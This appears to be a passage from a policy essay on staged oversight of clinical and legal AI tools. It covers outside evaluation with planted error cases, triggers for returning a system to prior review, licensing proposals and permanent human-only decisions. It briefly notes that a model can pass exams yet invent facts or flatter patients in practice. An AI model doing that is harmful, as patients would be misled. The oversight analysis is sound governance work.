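An outside evaluator should choose the sample and hold the planted cases, because otherwise the company designs the test of its own product. In an interview with Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute, the economist Alon Bergman draws this lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection. The vendor's good results did not guarantee good performance in a hospital's own patients. Utah has recruited outside evaluators, though the state keeps the final decision.

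Independent testing is harder to arrange in law than in medicine. A hospital can remove names from its records, but a client's dispute may be recognisable even without names, and showing the file to an outsider may put its confidentiality at risk. Regulators may have to rely mostly on invented files, with a smaller number of real ones that clients have agreed to share.

### Rules for stepping back

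A programme also needs a written rule for returning a tool to closer review, since a company with paying customers will find reasons to delay doing so. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a non-binding framework under which clinical authority must be "maintained through demonstrated performance", according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The association also supports auditing AI decision tools every year and after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines, TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports.

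There is little evidence about how such rules work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for monitoring and retiring models but few direct studies of organisations doing it.

The threshold for returning a system to prior review is hard to choose. Suppose a regulator will accept one serious error in 2,000 renewals, the system handles 1,000 a month, and doctors later find every error. If a single error sent the whole programme back to prior review, this would happen in about 39 per cent of months even if the system met the standard. If the trigger were four errors in three months, a system that just met the standard would go back in about 7 per cent of quarters, and one with five times the error rate would go back in about 94 per cent. However, patients would have to suffer four serious errors before the programme went back.

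A sensible compromise is to use both. One serious error would stop automated renewals of the drug concerned until someone finds the cause, and four in a quarter would return every drug to prior review. Someone outside the company should decide what counts as serious. The company also has to keep enough doctors available to review renewals, because otherwise returning to prior review would leave patients waiting.

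### Two illustrative gates

The table combines these remedies in two example gates. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested either gate. For one group of drugs, passing the prescription gate replaces prior review with review within a day afterwards. Passing the debt gate means a lawyer reads a sample of the documents instead of all of them.

| | Repeat prescriptions | Small debt claims |
|---|---|---|
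| Sample | 300 requests; an outside doctor decides from the full health record before seeing the draft | 200 claims, half of them defended, and 50 enquiries the system turned away; an outside solicitor decides first, with the clients' consent |
| Test cases | 60 wrong drafts, of which reviewers must stop 54; 60 invented patients for each hard stop, with no misses | 60 invented files with one fault each, such as an expired claim, a part-paid invoice or the wrong company's name; the system must catch all of them |
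| Outcome measure | Overdue tests, dose changes and emergency visits after 90 days, compared with similar patients whose own clinics renewed the drug | Claims lost or struck out within a year; for settlements, the sum recovered against the solicitor's earlier estimate |
| Trigger for stepping back | One serious error stops that drug; four in a quarter, or a new model, restore prior review for the group | One missed time limit or claim against the wrong party restores prior review; a new model or court rule means repeating the test files first |

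Passing the prescription gate still doesn't prove that serious errors are very rare. Even with doctors who catch every error, 300 clean requests are compatible with a serious error in 1 per cent of renewals. After the gate, reviewers therefore check every case the next day instead of a sample. The planted drafts matter because these reviewers remain the main protection at that stage.

The 50 rejected enquiries may be the most valuable part of the debt gate, because nobody else would check them. Waiting a year for outcomes burdens a small firm, so a regulator might let sampling begin earlier for undefended claims.

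### Licensing the system like a clinician

Some doctors and lawyers think states should license clinical AI instead of negotiating stages with each company. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes this, and Penn LDI describes the details. A system would pass national examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" in an accredited health centre. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, demand changes or revoke the licence. A public database would list disciplined models.

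Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar licence in April 2026. An AI would have to match the median human score on all three steps of the American medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients under review. The licence would cover one setting and last a year or two. In a rural clinic that has lost its doctors, for example, the AI might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe.

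Licensing proposals are closer to staging than they first appear to be. A residency is a stage with prior review, and requiring "adequate performance" on a set number of patients raises the same questions about rare errors and tired reviewers. Licensing does add a common standard. Bressman complains that under the approach emerging in Utah and elsewhere, companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance later. He compares this with American medicine before the 1910 Flexner Report exposed how uneven its schools were.

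The examinations are the weakest part. Bressman himself writes that a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can answer the questions well and still invent facts or flatter the patient in practice. People who have the knowledge an exam samples have usually also done years of supervised work, but a model can have that knowledge without the experience, so the decision to pass it has to depend mostly on the residency.

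Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, welcome the flexibility of licensing but say that someone, probably a central regulator, would still have to test each model's potential for harm before release. They also doubt whether medical boards could develop the necessary expertise and regard liability as unresolved.

A licence can also make a stage easier to pass. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company gets a two-year provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. An understaffed office could therefore let a system through by falling behind. The August version, Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services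 Act* (2026), requires a two-thirds vote of a special board for any rule that restricts what the AI may do. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa.

Nonalgorithmic's deeper objection is that a doctor's licence binds a person whom a board can question about a decision. The model law instead licenses a company, and it shields the company's medical director from automatic liability for what the AI does. England's licensing of Garfield partly avoids this problem, because named solicitors answer for the firm's work.

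The American Medical Association accepts the word "licensure" only for permission to perform a defined clinical function. It opposes anything broader, as is clear from the title of an article it published in November, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

### Decisions that always need a professional

The other option is to fix the level for each type of task permanently. *Beyond the Exam*, in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes "redlines", decisions that stay under human authority however capable the AI becomes. Its concern is accountability, so better test results would not resolve it. In the letter quoted by KUER, Utah's medical board came close to this view when it called refills a task "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports a policy against using AI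 as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing.

Fixed limits are simple to state and often simple to enforce. Utah's pilots already exclude controlled drugs, and Garfield's system may not propose case law. Fixed limits also make sense where errors would be so rare, deadly and hard to trace that no affordable trial could show that a system is safe.

Opponents reply that the professional may make the advice worse. A viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, argues that AI alone is likely to outperform doctors on cognitive tasks, whether or not the doctors use AI. The investor Vinod Khosla and the head of a health AI company helped write it, and both would benefit if the argument were accepted. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and several trials have found that doctors with AI do no better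 than the AI alone.

An emergency doctor argues in the Los Angeles Times that many Americans are choosing between AI and nothing, so a broad ban would leave them without care. The doctor has also joined a company that sells such AI. The argument is stronger against banning AI refills for stable patients than against banning unsupervised opioid prescribing, where a mistake could easily be worse than a delay.

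Task labels are also crude. Renewing a blood pressure tablet is routine until the patient's kidneys begin to fail, but a limit on "renewals" treats both cases alike. Requiring a professional to sign off guarantees a signature, but planted errors would still be needed to test whether the professional catches mistakes. Permanent limits therefore seem best for decisions that could cause severe and irreversible harm, with staged review for the rest.

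Utah has not specified which decisions AI should never make. Margaret Woolley Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told FOX 13 that nobody knows yet what those decisions are, because AI's abilities are changing so quickly. She added that "we always want to have a human involved somewhere", but a doctor who read only one prescription in twenty would meet that standard.
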